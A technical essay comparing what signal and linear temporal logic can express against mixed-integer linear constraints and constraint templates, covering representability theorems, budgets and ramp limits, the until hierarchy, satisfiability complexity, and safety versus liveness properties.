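At a fixed horizon, mixed-integer linear constraints can reproduce every STL formula with linear predicates, up to a small margin and over a bounded range. But ordinary STL cannot express every linear constraint. For example, x_0 + x_1 ≤ 1 limits the sum of a signal's values at two time steps, and no ordinary STL formula is equivalent to it.

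Temporal logic does express more than linear constraints without integer variables, because those constraints describe only convex sets. Adding real-valued variables does not close this gap, because one can always eliminate them. Suppose the only constraints on a real variable y are x_0 ≤ y and y ≤ 1 − x_1. A suitable y exists exactly when x_0 ≤ 1 − x_1, so we can replace both inequalities with x_0 + x_1 ≤ 1. The standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, does this for every pair of a lower and an upper bound on y, and the result is always another list of linear inequalities.

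### What integer variables can describe

In the mid-1980s Jeroslow and Lowe worked out exactly which sets linear constraints with integer variables can describe. *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability* (2017) credits them with ending a decade-long search. Their theorem covers linear inequalities with rational coefficients and any number of auxiliary variables, real or integer. Such constraints can describe a set if and only if it has the form

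(P_1 ∪ ... ∪ P_k) + {n_1 r_1 + ... + n_t r_t : each n_j is 0, 1, 2, ...}

where each P_i is a bounded polyhedron with rational corners and each r_j is a vector of whole numbers. In other words, one takes finitely many bounded pieces and copies them over and over along the steps r_j. For the half-line x ≥ 1, the piece [1, 2] and the step 1 are enough. For the set of all whole numbers, the piece is the point 0 and the steps are 1 and −1.

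Every step applies to every piece, so mixed-integer linear constraints cannot describe some simple sets, such as "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" on the whole real line. This set extends without limit to the left and the pieces are bounded, so a description would need a step that is a negative whole number, −s. The point 0.5 + s is at least 1.5, so it belongs to the set, but adding the step −s gives 0.5, which does not.

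If all the integer variables are binary, the same restriction means that the set must be a finite union of polyhedra that are all unbounded in the same directions. A polyhedron has the same unbounded directions at each of its points, so if x can decrease for ever while z = 0, it can also decrease for ever while z = 1. The two halves of the "or" therefore cannot extend in opposite directions. The big-M encoding needs bounded variables for the same reason.

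The restriction matters in ordinary planning. *Mixed-integer convex representability* (Lubin, Zadik and Vielma, 2016) recalls Jeroslow and Lowe's example of a fixed cost of production, where making any positive amount costs 1 and making nothing costs 0. If production has no upper limit, it can grow for ever at a cost of 1, so the shared directions would also let it grow for ever from zero at no cost. Modellers avoid this problem by capping production.

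Limiting the range also lets the constraints express "or". A bounded set leaves no room for steps, so the theorem reduces to finite unions of bounded polyhedra. Basu, Ryan and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Mixed-integer bilevel representability*, prove that mixed-integer linear constraints and finite unions of polyhedra describe the same bounded sets, and that for unbounded sets neither class contains the other. Their examples are the bow-tie |y| ≤ |x|, a union of two wedges that the constraints cannot describe, and the set of all whole numbers, which the constraints can describe but which is not a finite union of polyhedra. On an unbounded range, then, STL can express "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" and the constraints cannot, while the constraints can express "x is a whole number" and a formula with finitely many linear predicates cannot. Positions, speeds and voltages all have limits, so the logic's advantage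 here matters little in practice.

The advantage also disappears if the constraints need not be strictly linear. A complementarity constraint requires that at least one of two non-negative variables p and q is zero. Add x ≤ p and x ≥ 1 − q. Then either p = 0 and x ≤ 0, or q = 0 and x ≥ 1. The other variable can be as large as necessary, so no M is needed. Basu and colleagues prove that linear constraints with complementarity describe exactly the finite unions of polyhedra, bounded or not. Lubin and colleagues achieve the same with convex constraints and binary variables. They split x into u + w, one part for each option, and impose u² ≤ z_1 t and w² ≤ z_2 t, where z_1 + z_2 = 1 and t is a free non-negative variable. The part whose binary is 0 must be 0, while the other can be arbitrarily large because t has no upper bound.

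Rounding can replace the integer variables. Basu, Martin and colleagues prove in *Mixed-integer linear representability, disjunctions, and Chvátal functions* (2017) that linear inequalities with rounding describe exactly the sets in the Jeroslow–Lowe theorem. For x between −10 and 10, for instance, "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" is equivalent to the single inequality 11⌈x/10⌉ − x ≤ 10, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The left side is 0 at x = 0, 10.5 at x = 0.5, and 10 at x = 1.

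Even convex constraints with integer variables cannot describe some familiar regions. Lubin and colleagues prove that they cannot describe a set containing infinitely many points for which the midpoint of every pair lies outside the set. If they could, each of these points would satisfy the constraints with some choice of integer values. There are only finitely many patterns of odd and even, so two of the points would share a pattern, and the averages of their integer values would also be integers. By convexity, the midpoint of the two points would then satisfy the constraints, even though it lies outside the set. The paper applies this result to a ring. It also applies to the region outside a disc, because the midpoint of any two points on the circle lies inside it. An STL predicate such as "the distance from the centre is at least 1" describes that region, but the nonlinear predicate makes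 this possible, since the formula contains no temporal operator.

### A budget that no formula can state

A similar pigeonhole argument shows that STL cannot express some linear constraints. Let x_0 and x_1 be non-negative, such as the power a machine draws in two successive hours, and require x_0 + x_1 ≤ 1. Suppose some STL formula held for exactly the pairs that meet this requirement. Each STL predicate depends on the state at a single step, so by the implicant theorem of Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, the formula is equivalent to a finite list of alternatives, each consisting of conditions on x_0 alone and conditions on x_1 alone. The pairs that satisfy one alternative form a rectangle, in the sense that every permitted value of x_0 goes with every permitted value of x_1.

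Infinitely many pairs use up the budget exactly, such as (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), but there are only finitely many rectangles, so two of these pairs must lie in the same rectangle, say (s, 1 − s) and (t, 1 − t) with s < t. The rectangle also contains (t, 1 − s), whose sum is 1 + t − s, which is more than 1. For example, a rectangle containing (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) would also contain (0.6, 0.8), whose sum is 1.4. The formula therefore accepts a pair that exceeds the budget, so no such formula exists. The argument holds even if the predicates are nonlinear, and however deeply the formula nests "until".

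The same proof, using points on the line x_1 = x_0 + r instead, covers a limit on how fast a quantity may rise, x_1 − x_0 ≤ r, which engineers call a ramp limit. It also covers a limit on an average and the requirement that a system finish where it started. If the robot on a line can move at most 2 units per step, it has a ramp limit, |x_{t+1} − x_t| ≤ 2. No STL formula over its positions can state this limit, although it takes only two linear inequalities per step.

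A temporal-logic formula can approximate a budget constraint. The condition x_0 + x_1 ≤ 1 holds exactly when the budget can be split at some y so that x_0 ≤ y and x_1 ≤ 1 − y. For each fixed y, these two conditions define a rectangle, and a formula can list finitely many rectangles. With y = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the formula is an "or" of eleven "and"s. It never accepts a total above 1, and it accepts every total up to 0.9. For a budget over 24 hourly values, the same construction needs a grid of 230 units to reach the same accuracy. The formula then has one "and" for each way to split 230 units among 24 hours, which is more than 10^32 in all, while the exact requirement is a single linear inequality.

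### Adding sums and counts to the logic

*Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2021) extends STL to handle such requirements by adding two kinds of predicate. An integral predicate with window [a,b] holds at time t if the integral of some function of the signal from t + a to t + b is at least c. The window may reach into the past, so "at least 11 metres in the last 10 seconds" is a single predicate. A derivative predicate bounds the rate of change. For sampled signals, the integral becomes a sum over the steps in the window and the derivative becomes the difference between neighbouring samples, so the two predicates cover budgets and ramp limits.

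The encoding hardly changes. The usual big-M pair still ties a binary variable to the predicate, but the inequality now contains a sum over several steps instead of the state at one step. One binary covers the whole window, and the logical and temporal operators are encoded as before. The solver needs nothing new, because linear constraints could always include such sums even though the logic's syntax had no way to express them.

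Earlier work kept the logic's syntax and changed how it scores a trajectory, such as by summing margins over time. Buyukkocak and colleagues show that these scores can be wrong about whether a signal meets a requirement on a sum of its values. For example, the signal 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 meets the requirement "at some point, two successive values add up to at least 3" with a margin of exactly 0, because its last two values add up to 3. The closest earlier measure gives −4, which indicates a violation.

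Their experiment simulates a robot that monitors wildlife for 20 seconds. It must spend 3 seconds in region A and 6 seconds in region B, cover at least 2 metres in each direction while in B, and accelerate gently in both regions. If it enters region C, where the animals are hostile, its horizontal speed must be at least 1 metre per second. The team planned the route with both new kinds of predicate (distance and acceleration), with only one, and with neither. Only the plan with neither went through C. In the others, the robot drove round C because the acceleration limit kept it from reaching the required speed in time, or because the distance requirement alone made it slow down inside B.

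The example shows that the new predicates change plans in the intended way, but it is weak evidence that this robot needed them. The robot's acceleration is its control input, and the paper concedes that one could limit it directly. The distance requirement also needs more binary variables than the encoding suggests. Movement to the left and to the right both count towards the 2 metres, so a minimum on the total involves an "or" at each step, and these choices need their own binary variables.

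Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, extend STL with a count instead of a sum. Their new operator takes a formula A, a window and a number τ, and holds if A is true at τ or more steps of the window. Their motivating case is an electrical standard, IEEE 1547-2018, which limits how long a small power source may push the grid's voltage too high. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total. With samples every 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage must stay below that level at 599,984 or more of 600,000 steps. The margin of the new operator is the τ-th largest margin of A in the window. If A has margins 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4 over seven steps, then "A at 4 or more steps" has margin 3, the fourth largest. (The paper gives 4 for this example, which is the third largest.)

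Chen and colleagues state that their logic is strictly more expressive than STL, and that no STL formula can capture cumulative time. This is wrong for the sampled signals and bounded windows in their definition. "A at 2 or more of steps 0, 1 and 2" means the same as (A0 and A1) or (A0 and A2) or (A1 and A2), which is an STL formula. Any count over a bounded window can be written as a finite "or" of "and"s. The same is not true of a sum of real values, which STL cannot express, as the rectangle argument shows. The cumulative-time operator does make formulas shorter. Written as a flat list, the 1.7 limit for a single window has about 10^79 alternatives. Nesting the choices would shorten the formula a great deal, but an engineer would still have to construct it. The equivalence with STL shown here does not cover counting over runs of every length.

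If z_t is the binary variable for "A holds at step t", mixed-integer constraints can express the count with one more row, z_0 + z_1 + ... + z_n ≥ τ. Chen and colleagues give no such encoding because they monitor signals rather than plan them. However, *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022) already counts satisfied steps inside a mixed-integer encoding of STL to measure how much a specification's timing must be relaxed.

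Stopping early reduced the total computing time in one monitoring experiment but not in the other. The monitor reads a signal as it arrives and stops once the rest can no longer change the verdict. In 100 simulated minutes of a small power grid with short circuits, it stopped early 92 times on the full voltage requirement. This cut the simulation time from 5,370 seconds to 2,975, while the monitor's own computing took 200 seconds. The second experiment simulated an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Blood glucose had to be above 180 mg/dL for less than a quarter of a 24-hour period. One simulated patient had three high periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. None of them breaks the 360-minute limit alone, but together they last 380 minutes, and the monitor detected the violation at about 20:55. These simulations ran so quickly, however, that monitoring took longer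 than the simulation time it avoided. On the combined glucose requirement, the monitor ran for 92 seconds and shortened the simulations by about 1.5 seconds over 100 runs.

### Moving the sum into the model

Ordinary STL can express a budget without new syntax if the system's state includes a running total. With a state variable s defined by s_0 = 0 and s_{t+1} = s_t + x_t, the requirement x_0 + x_1 ≤ 1 becomes s_2 ≤ 1, a predicate on a single moment, and "always s ≤ 1" caps the total over any longer horizon. For a ramp limit, a variable p with p_{t+1} = x_t stores the previous value, so x_t − p_t ≤ r also refers to one moment. Many engineering models already include variables like these, such as a battery's charge, which is a running total of the power that flows in and out.

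For moving windows, the reply requires many more variables. Buyukkocak and colleagues consider the reply themselves, using a signal H(t) that accumulates x from time 0 to time t. The amount within a window is H(t + b) − H(t + a), which again compares two moments. They note that the definition of STL allows predicates over several moments, although authors rarely use them. But a linear predicate over several moments is itself the linear constraint that ordinary STL lacks. To keep every predicate to one moment, the model needs delayed copies of H, one for each step of the window. A ten-second window sampled once a second needs ten extra variables, and the one-minute window of the voltage standard needs 600,000. A running count is harder still, because it goes up by 1 only when a condition holds, and a linear equation cannot express that without a binary variable.

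If the model may contain any accumulators, STL can express every bounded set of trajectories that mixed-integer linear constraints describe at a fixed horizon. Such a set is a finite union of polyhedra, each defined by a list of inequalities of the form a_0 x_0 + ... + a_N x_N ≤ b. Each inequality gets its own accumulator, which adds a_t x_t at step t, so its final total equals the left side of the inequality. The formula then only has to require that, at the end, all the totals for at least one polyhedron are within their limits.

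The temporal operators in that formula only pick out the last step. The equations s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t x_t accumulate the weighted sum. They are linear constraints that link each moment to the next, and a formula whose predicates each refer to a single moment cannot express such a link by itself. The extra power therefore comes from the linear constraints in the model.

An accumulator moves part of the requirement from the specification into the world model, which matters for a guarantee that rests on a separate world model and safety specification, as in the proposals of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. A reader of "always s ≤ 1" has to find the equation for s to learn what the budget covers. If a programmer resets the total every morning when the limit was meant for a week, the formula stays the same and the proof still succeeds, but the system may use seven times its budget. The inequality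 x_0 + ... + x_N ≤ 1 and the integral predicate both keep the whole requirement in the specification, where a reviewer would look for it.

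## Nested until when the horizon is not fixed

The comparison so far has kept the horizon N fixed. If N can vary, the formula should be compared with a constraint template rather than a single constraint set.

For the robot on a line without its deadlines, the formula is (x ≤ 2) U (x ≤ 0). A template for the same requirement can reuse the binaries p_t for "x_t ≤ 2" and c_t for "x_t ≤ 0", plus a variable u_t that equals 1 if the robot must still meet the requirement from step t onwards:

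- u_0 = 1
- u_t ≤ c_t + p_t, for t in 0..N
- u_t ≤ c_t + u_{t+1}, for t in 0..N−1
- u_N ≤ c_N

While the robot is away from the charger, the second line keeps it at x ≤ 2 and the third carries the requirement to the next step. The last line makes the robot reach the charger by step N. The template relies on an axiom of temporal logic listed in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983): "A until B" holds now exactly if B holds now, or if A holds now and "A until B" holds at the next step.

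### Counting unanswered requests

With an open horizon, an "until" nested inside another "until" can express requirements that a single "until" cannot. Etessami and Wilke proved in *An Until Hierarchy for Temporal Logic* (1996) that each additional level of nesting makes new requirements expressible. Their later paper, *An Until Hierarchy and Other Applications of an Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Game* (2000), gives the proof.

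Their example concerns a process that sends requests and waits for responses. At each step there is either a request (a), a response (b) or neither (c). The requirement FAIR_k forbids any stretch of the run that contains k requests and no response. A run violates FAIR_3 exactly if it satisfies

F(a ∧ X(c U (a ∧ X(c U a)))).

The operator X, "next", refers to the following step, so X A means the same as F[1,1] A. The formula is true when there is a request at some step, then nothing happens until a second request, and then nothing happens until a third. It needs the looser "until", which lets A lapse at the moment B happens, because a and c never occur at the same step. FAIR_3 is the negation of this formula and has two nested "until"s. FAIR_k takes k − 1 levels, and by the theorem k − 2 are never enough, no matter how many "next"s and "eventually"s the formula contains.

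The proof compares two runs that only a deeply nested formula can tell apart. For FAIR_3, one run has exactly two requests before each response, forever. The other is the same run with an extra request at the front, so it starts with three. Long idle gaps separate the events. Two players play a game with a marker on the first step of each run. In each round, player I chooses an operator and moves one marker forward, and player II replies with the other marker. Player I wins if the markers ever stand on different events. After the reply in an "until" round, player I may move player II's marker back to any step it jumped over. Player II must then find a matching step among those that player I's marker jumped over.

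Etessami and Wilke prove that player II can survive a given number of "until" rounds and other rounds exactly when no formula with that much nesting distinguishes the two runs. "Next" rounds do not help player I, because the idle gaps are longer than the number of such rounds. "Eventually" rounds do not help either, because player II can jump to a step from which both runs continue identically. An "until" round gets player I only one request closer to the point where the runs differ, so telling two requests from three takes two such rounds. The proof uses infinite runs, but the argument also works if one cuts them off late enough.

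Past operators reduce the nesting needed but do not eliminate it. "Since" is the mirror image of "until", so a formula with both can start at the middle request and count outwards in both directions. Detecting seven unanswered requests this way takes a nesting depth of three instead of six, and Etessami and Wilke prove that a depth of two is not enough.

In a template, k is only a number. Let a_t and b_t be 1 if step t has a request or a response, and let n_t keep count of the unanswered requests, starting from n_{−1} = 0:

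n_t ≥ n_{t−1} + a_t − k·b_t and 0 ≤ n_t ≤ k − 1, for t in 0..N.

Each request raises n_t by 1, a response allows it to return to 0, and the upper limit on n_t rules out the k-th unanswered request. The constraints are written the same way for k = 3 and k = 1,000, while the formula for FAIR_1000 needs 999 nested "until"s.

First-order logic has variables for time steps and can say that one comes before another. Its shortest sentence for FAIR_k also grows only with the logarithm of k, because it can pick the request in the middle of a stretch and describe both halves with one clause. Borchert and Tesson (2004) report the same mismatch between the two logics on a larger scale in *The atnext/atprevious Hierarchy on the Starfree Languages*. The standard classification of these properties counts how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in a first-order sentence, and its second-lowest level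 already contains properties from every level of the until hierarchy. A requirement that needs deeply nested "until"s can thus be simple by another measure.

An algorithm can work out how deeply a requirement needs to nest "until". *Temporal Logic and Semidirect Products* (Thérien and Wilke, 1996) showed how to decide, for each depth, whether a given requirement is expressible at that depth. The method starts from a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it at the end. Each finite sequence of events moves the automaton from state to state, and these movements combine to form a finite algebraic structure called a semigroup. Putting one formula inside another corresponds to a certain product of semigroups. A requirement therefore has until depth at most k exactly if its semigroup belongs to the k-fold product of the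 class for depth 1, which finite semigroup theory provides a way to test. The same question for "until" and "since" together was still open when *Classifying Discrete Temporal Properties* (Wilke, 1999) surveyed the field. *Nesting Until and Since in Linear Temporal Logic* (Thérien and Wilke, 2004) settled it for finite runs, using a different product.

Once N is fixed, the hierarchy collapses to its lowest level, where formulas contain no "until". A run with horizon 5 has six steps, and five nested "next"s reach the last of them. With three possible events per step there are 3^6 = 729 runs, so any requirement can be written as an "or" of at most 729 descriptions, none of which contains "until". A violation of FAIR_3 needs only 20 alternatives, one for each way to choose three steps out of six, with requests at those steps and no response in between. Etessami and Wilke's proof does not apply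 because it needs idle gaps longer than the number of nested "next"s, and a fixed horizon limits the gaps but not the number of "next"s. The number of alternatives grows quickly with the horizon, though, and at 1,000 steps there are 166,167,000 ways to choose three.

### Every even step

Even with unlimited nesting, LTL cannot express some simple requirements. Wolper's example is "p holds at every even step", where p may or may not hold at the odd steps. A program has such a requirement if it must check a condition every second step and may also check it in between. Requiring p to hold at the start and then alternate with not-p is too strict, because it rejects a run in which p always holds.

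Wolper proves that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all runs where p fails exactly once, after step n. For instance, a formula with 10 "next" operators has the same value whether p fails only at step 12 or only at step 13. Failing at step 12 violates the requirement that p hold at every even step, but failing at step 13 does not, so the formula cannot express that requirement. The same argument applies to "every third step" and any other interval of two or more steps.

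Wolper worked with infinite runs, but the result also holds for finite ones. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) brings together the classical results on what LTL can express over finite runs. LTL expresses exactly what first-order logic over the time steps can, which is also what star-free regular expressions can. Regular expressions describe sequences by joining patterns, choosing between them and repeating them. Star-free expressions don't allow unrestricted repetition, but they can describe every sequence that doesn't match a given pattern. Full regular expressions are as powerful as finite automata, and LTL is strictly weaker than both.

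Wilke's survey gives a practical test for whether LTL can express a requirement. LTL can do so if and only if no sequence of events, when repeated, drives the smallest automaton for the requirement round a cycle of two or more states. The automaton for "p at every even step" has to track whether the next step is even or odd, so one p switches it from one state to the other and a second p switches it back. This is a cycle of two states, so LTL cannot express the requirement.

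A template needs one line:

p[2t] = 1, for t in 0..⌊N/2⌋.

The modelling language makes this possible by letting the modeller calculate with time indices. A modeller can avoid index arithmetic by adding an auxiliary binary variable q that alternates between 1 and 0, with the constraints q_0 = 1, q_{t+1} = 1 − q_t and p_t ≥ q_t. Wolper considers the same device for temporal logic, with a formula that begins "there is some q such that" and continues with these three conditions. But allowing formulas to introduce auxiliary variables in this way makes satisfiability much harder to decide: no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time required. Constraint modellers routinely add auxiliary variables without this difficulty because they solve for only one horizon at a time.

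Some extensions of the logic solve the problem with less computation. Wolper adds operators defined by simple grammars, which make the logic as expressive as regular expressions without making it harder to decide. De Giacomo and Vardi do something similar for finite runs with linear dynamic logic (LDLf), whose formulas can use regular expressions to pick out steps. In LDLf the requirement is [(true; true)*] p, meaning that p holds at every second step, starting with the current one. Smith and Vardi (2021), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, put automata directly into formulas and also keep the decision problem as easy as for LTL. An engineer can also keep the logic unchanged, add the clock q to the system model, and write "always, if q then p". Part of the requirement is then outside the specification, as with the running totals for budgets.

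### Templates beyond automata

A template that uses only binary variables and applies the same constraints to every pair of neighbouring steps has exactly the expressive power of a finite automaton. The auxiliary binaries store the automaton's state, and the constraints between neighbouring steps describe its moves. Such a template can express everything that LTL and LDLf can.

Templates can express more when they use numerical variables. For example, the single equation a_0 + ... + a_N = b_0 + ... + b_N requires a run to contain as many responses as requests. No finite automaton can check this for every N. An automaton with m states must reach the same state after two different numbers of requests, i and j, because there are m + 1 numbers from 0 to m but only m states. If i responses follow, it gives the same verdict in both cases, although the counts match in only one. LTL and LDLf therefore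 cannot express the requirement either.

Which requirements templates can describe depends on what may generate them. If any computer program that runs in time polynomial in N may do so, templates describe exactly the requirements in NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. One half of this claim, that templates cover all of NP, rests on a theorem that Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved independently in the early 1970s. They showed how to write the steps of any polynomial-time check as a polynomial number of clauses such as "y_1 or not y_2 or y_3". Each clause is a linear inequality in binaries, in this case y_1 + (1 − y_2) + y_3 ≥ 1.

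The other half is that templates cannot go beyond NP. Del Pia, Dey and Molinaro (2014) prove in *Mixed-integer Quadratic Programming is in NP* that if a set of linear constraints with some integer variables has a solution, it has one that takes polynomially many digits to write down. (Their theorem also allows one quadratic expression.) To show that a run meets a template, one can therefore generate the constraints and supply values for the auxiliary variables, and a computer can check both quickly.

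LTL on finite runs lies far below this limit. Borchert and Tesson point out that a computer can check a formula on a run in time proportional to the run's length, by evaluating each part of the formula at every step, starting with the innermost. Templates can also express requirements for which nobody knows a fast check. For example, a run might list the lengths of some jobs and satisfy the requirement if the jobs can be split between two machines so that both have the same total length. The template uses one binary variable per job to choose its machine.

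The extra power of templates makes some questions about them impossible for an algorithm to answer. Two such questions, which concern all horizons at once, are whether any run of any length satisfies the specification and whether one requirement always implies another. De Giacomo and Vardi show that an algorithm can answer both questions for LTL and LDLf, but no algorithm can answer them for templates in general. A template can describe the first N steps of an arbitrary computer program and require that the program has stopped by step N. This template has a solution for some N exactly if the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. A few inequalities per step are enough to describe the program, because a machine with two counters can simulate any program.

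Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, recommend looking for mistakes in specifications by testing each requirement and its negation for satisfiability, and then all the requirements together. If no run can violate a requirement, its author has probably made a mistake, and if no run satisfies all of them, the system cannot be built. With a general template, one can run these tests only for particular values of N. A modeller who uses only binary variables and constraints between neighbouring steps can still test every N, because the template is then an automaton. LTL's syntax enforces a similar restriction, so nobody has to check that the modeller has followed it.

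### Short formulas and long runs

Deciding whether any finite run satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness by writing planning problems as formulas. Each formula describes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes, so the runs that satisfy it are the valid plans.

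Such plans can be very long. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, one moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so a constraint set needs variables for more than a million steps, while the formula has to describe only 20 discs and 3 pegs. A polynomial-time translation from LTL formulas to constraint sets that have a solution exactly when the formula does would imply that PSPACE equals NP. Most complexity theorists think that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

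Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable becomes NP-complete if the length of the run is limited in advance. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) credits this result to *LTL on Finite and Process Traces* (Fionda and Greco, 2018). The run then serves as a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. Mixed-integer translation works well in this setting, since at a modest horizon the formula and the constraints belong to the same complexity class.

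The difficulty returns, and is greater, when operators have time bounds. Li and colleagues study Mission-time LTL, a logic for aircraft and spacecraft requirements in which every temporal operator has a window with whole-number limits. Every formula thus has a fixed horizon, yet they prove that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time. This is because the limits are written as numerals, so each added digit makes the window about ten times longer. A limit of a million takes only seven digits.

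Both parts of the proof are correct. For the upper bound, the proof unrolls the formula into nested "next"s. The horizon is at most exponential in the formula's length, so one can guess a run as long as the horizon and check it. For the lower bound, the proof starts from an arbitrary non-deterministic computation of 2^k steps. The memory has 2^k cells at each step, so a run of 4^k steps can record the whole computation, one cell after another. To check that each memory state follows correctly from the last, the formula must compare positions that are 2^k steps apart. It can do this with a window whose limit is 2^k, which takes only about 0.3k digits to write.

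The difficulty comes entirely from writing the time limits as numerals. If they were written in tally marks, the horizon could not exceed the formula's length, and satisfiability would be in NP. Satisfiability is also easier when every window starts at 0, and Li and colleagues show that it is then PSPACE-complete. In that case, "A until B within 5 steps" implies "A until B within 9 steps", so an algorithm only has to remember the tightest deadline for each part of the formula.

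The result carries over to STL. *STLSat* (2026) points out that Mission-time LTL is the fragment of discrete-time STL that has bounded windows and only true-or-false signals. The two logics define "until" differently, but either version can express the other.

This means that no polynomial-time method can turn every formula with numeral time bounds into mixed-integer linear constraints that have a solution exactly when the formula does. The feasibility of such constraints is in NP, and NEXPTIME is provably larger than NP, so the result does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Claims that the encoding has polynomial size are true only relative to the horizon, since the size can be exponential in the formula's length.

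The simplest example is the formula F[0,1000000] p, "p happens within a million steps", which has 13 characters and covers just under 17 minutes at one step per millisecond. Its constraint set has 1,000,001 binaries and one inequality, p_0 + p_1 + ... + p_1000000 ≥ 1. A run with p only at step t satisfies the formula and a run without p does not, so the constraints must mention every p_t, and no rewriting can shorten them much. Kurtz and Lin's numbering of options would need only 20 binaries to choose the step, but it would still need a constraint for each step. Adding a zero to the bound makes the constraint set about ten times as long.

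Satisfiability tools can often do better than the worst case suggests. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a translation for the model checker nuXmv was fastest when the windows were shorter than about 100 steps, and one for the general solver Z3 scaled best overall. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) compares the Z3 translation with a tableau, which searches for a satisfying run by repeatedly splitting the formula into simpler cases. The tableau was much faster on random formulas and did better where several operators had very long windows. The Z3 translation did better on formulas from a NASA–Boeing collection that consisted mostly of ordinary "and" and "or".

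### Is brevity a kind of expressiveness?

Against a constraint set written out in full, the formula is exponentially shorter. Against a template, it has no such advantage. In a modelling language F[0,1000000] p becomes

sum{t in 0..1000000} p[t] >= 1,

which is about twice as long as the formula and also grows by one character when the limit gains a digit. The same holds for every operator with a window. If z[t] stands for F[a,b] A at step t, and y[t] for A, the line is z[t] ≤ sum{s in t+a..t+b} y[s]. "Always" also takes one line and "until" takes three, so a template for any formula is longer only by a roughly constant factor. In the other direction, the gap can be exponential, as with FAIR_1000. The software still has to fill in a million terms before the solver can start, but a tool that translates the formula has to do so as well.

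If formula length counted toward expressiveness, the power of a logic would depend on how its numbers are written. Mission-time LTL describes the same sets of runs whether its numbers are in tally marks or decimal, although the formulas differ in length. There is still a case for treating brevity as a kind of expressiveness, because some formulas that exist in principle are too long for any engineer to write. The approximate 24-hour budget in STL, for example, takes 10^32 alternatives.

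Logicians also distinguish first-order logic from LTL because, although both express the same properties, first-order sentences can be shorter by more than any fixed tower of exponentials. Etessami and Wilke derive this from a 1974 proof by Larry Stockmeyer. Some short first-order sentences are satisfied only by enormously long runs, while every satisfiable LTL formula has a satisfying run at most exponentially longer than the formula. This brevity makes the satisfiability of first-order sentences correspondingly slow to decide, whereas LTL satisfiability can be decided in polynomial memory.

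Under the preference for short descriptions in ARIA's 2024 call, a formula or a template is an acceptable way to write "within a million steps", but the written-out set of constraints is not.

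## Liveness and runs without an end

A constraint template covers runs of every length, but each of those runs is finite. Power grids and web servers are meant to run indefinitely, so computer scientists model them with infinite runs. LTL needs no new syntax for this. The formula G F p ("always eventually p"), with no time bounds on either operator, means that p happens infinitely often.

### Safety and liveness

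Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions of safety and liveness properties. They treat a program that stops as one that repeats its final state forever, so every run is infinite, and they define a property as the set of runs that have it.

A safety property, such as "two programs never write to the same file at once", rules out some bad event. Every violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A liveness property, such as "the program eventually stops" or "every request eventually gets an answer", requires some good event. Every finite beginning of a run can be continued in at least one way that satisfies the property.

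An "until" without a deadline combines a safety property with a liveness property and is itself neither. Under the robot's requirement (x ≤ 2) U (x ≤ 0), x must never exceed 2 before the robot reaches the charger (safety), and the robot must eventually reach it (liveness). In the template for this formula, only the last line, u_N ≤ c_N, ensures that the robot arrives. An infinite run has no step N, so that line cannot be included, and without it the template accepts a robot that stays at x = 2 for ever.

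Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result also follows directly from the definitions. For any property P, call a finite beginning of a run hopeless if none of its continuations has P. Let S be the set of runs with no hopeless beginning. S is a safety property, because every run outside S has a hopeless beginning, and no continuation of that beginning is in S. Let L be the set of runs that have P or have a hopeless beginning. L is a liveness property, because every continuation of a hopeless beginning is in L, and any other beginning has a continuation with P. A run in both S and L has no hopeless beginning, so it has P. Conversely, every run with P is in both.

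The only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one that every run has. A less intuitive theorem in the same paper is that, if the system has at least two states, a and b, any property P is the conjunction of two liveness properties: "P, or the run eventually stays in a forever" and "P, or the run eventually stays in b forever". No run can stay in both forever, so the conjunction is equivalent to P. Two requirements that each seem only to demand progress can therefore combine into a strict prohibition.

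To prove a safety property, one finds a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

### Again and again, or every ten steps

No set of constraints on x_0, ..., x_N, linear or not, is equivalent to G F p, however large N is. A run in which p happens at every step satisfies G F p, so it would have to satisfy any equivalent set of constraints. A second run that has the same states through step N, but in which p never happens afterward, would satisfy those constraints too, since none of them mentions a later step. But the second run violates G F p, so the constraints can't be equivalent to it.

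Even an infinite collection of constraints can describe only safety properties if each constraint covers finitely many steps. A run that violates the collection violates one of its constraints, and the violation can be detected by the last step that constraint mentions. The inequality p_t + p_{t+1} + p_{t+2} + ... ≥ 1, imposed for every t, expresses G F p, but no solver accepts an inequality with infinitely many terms.

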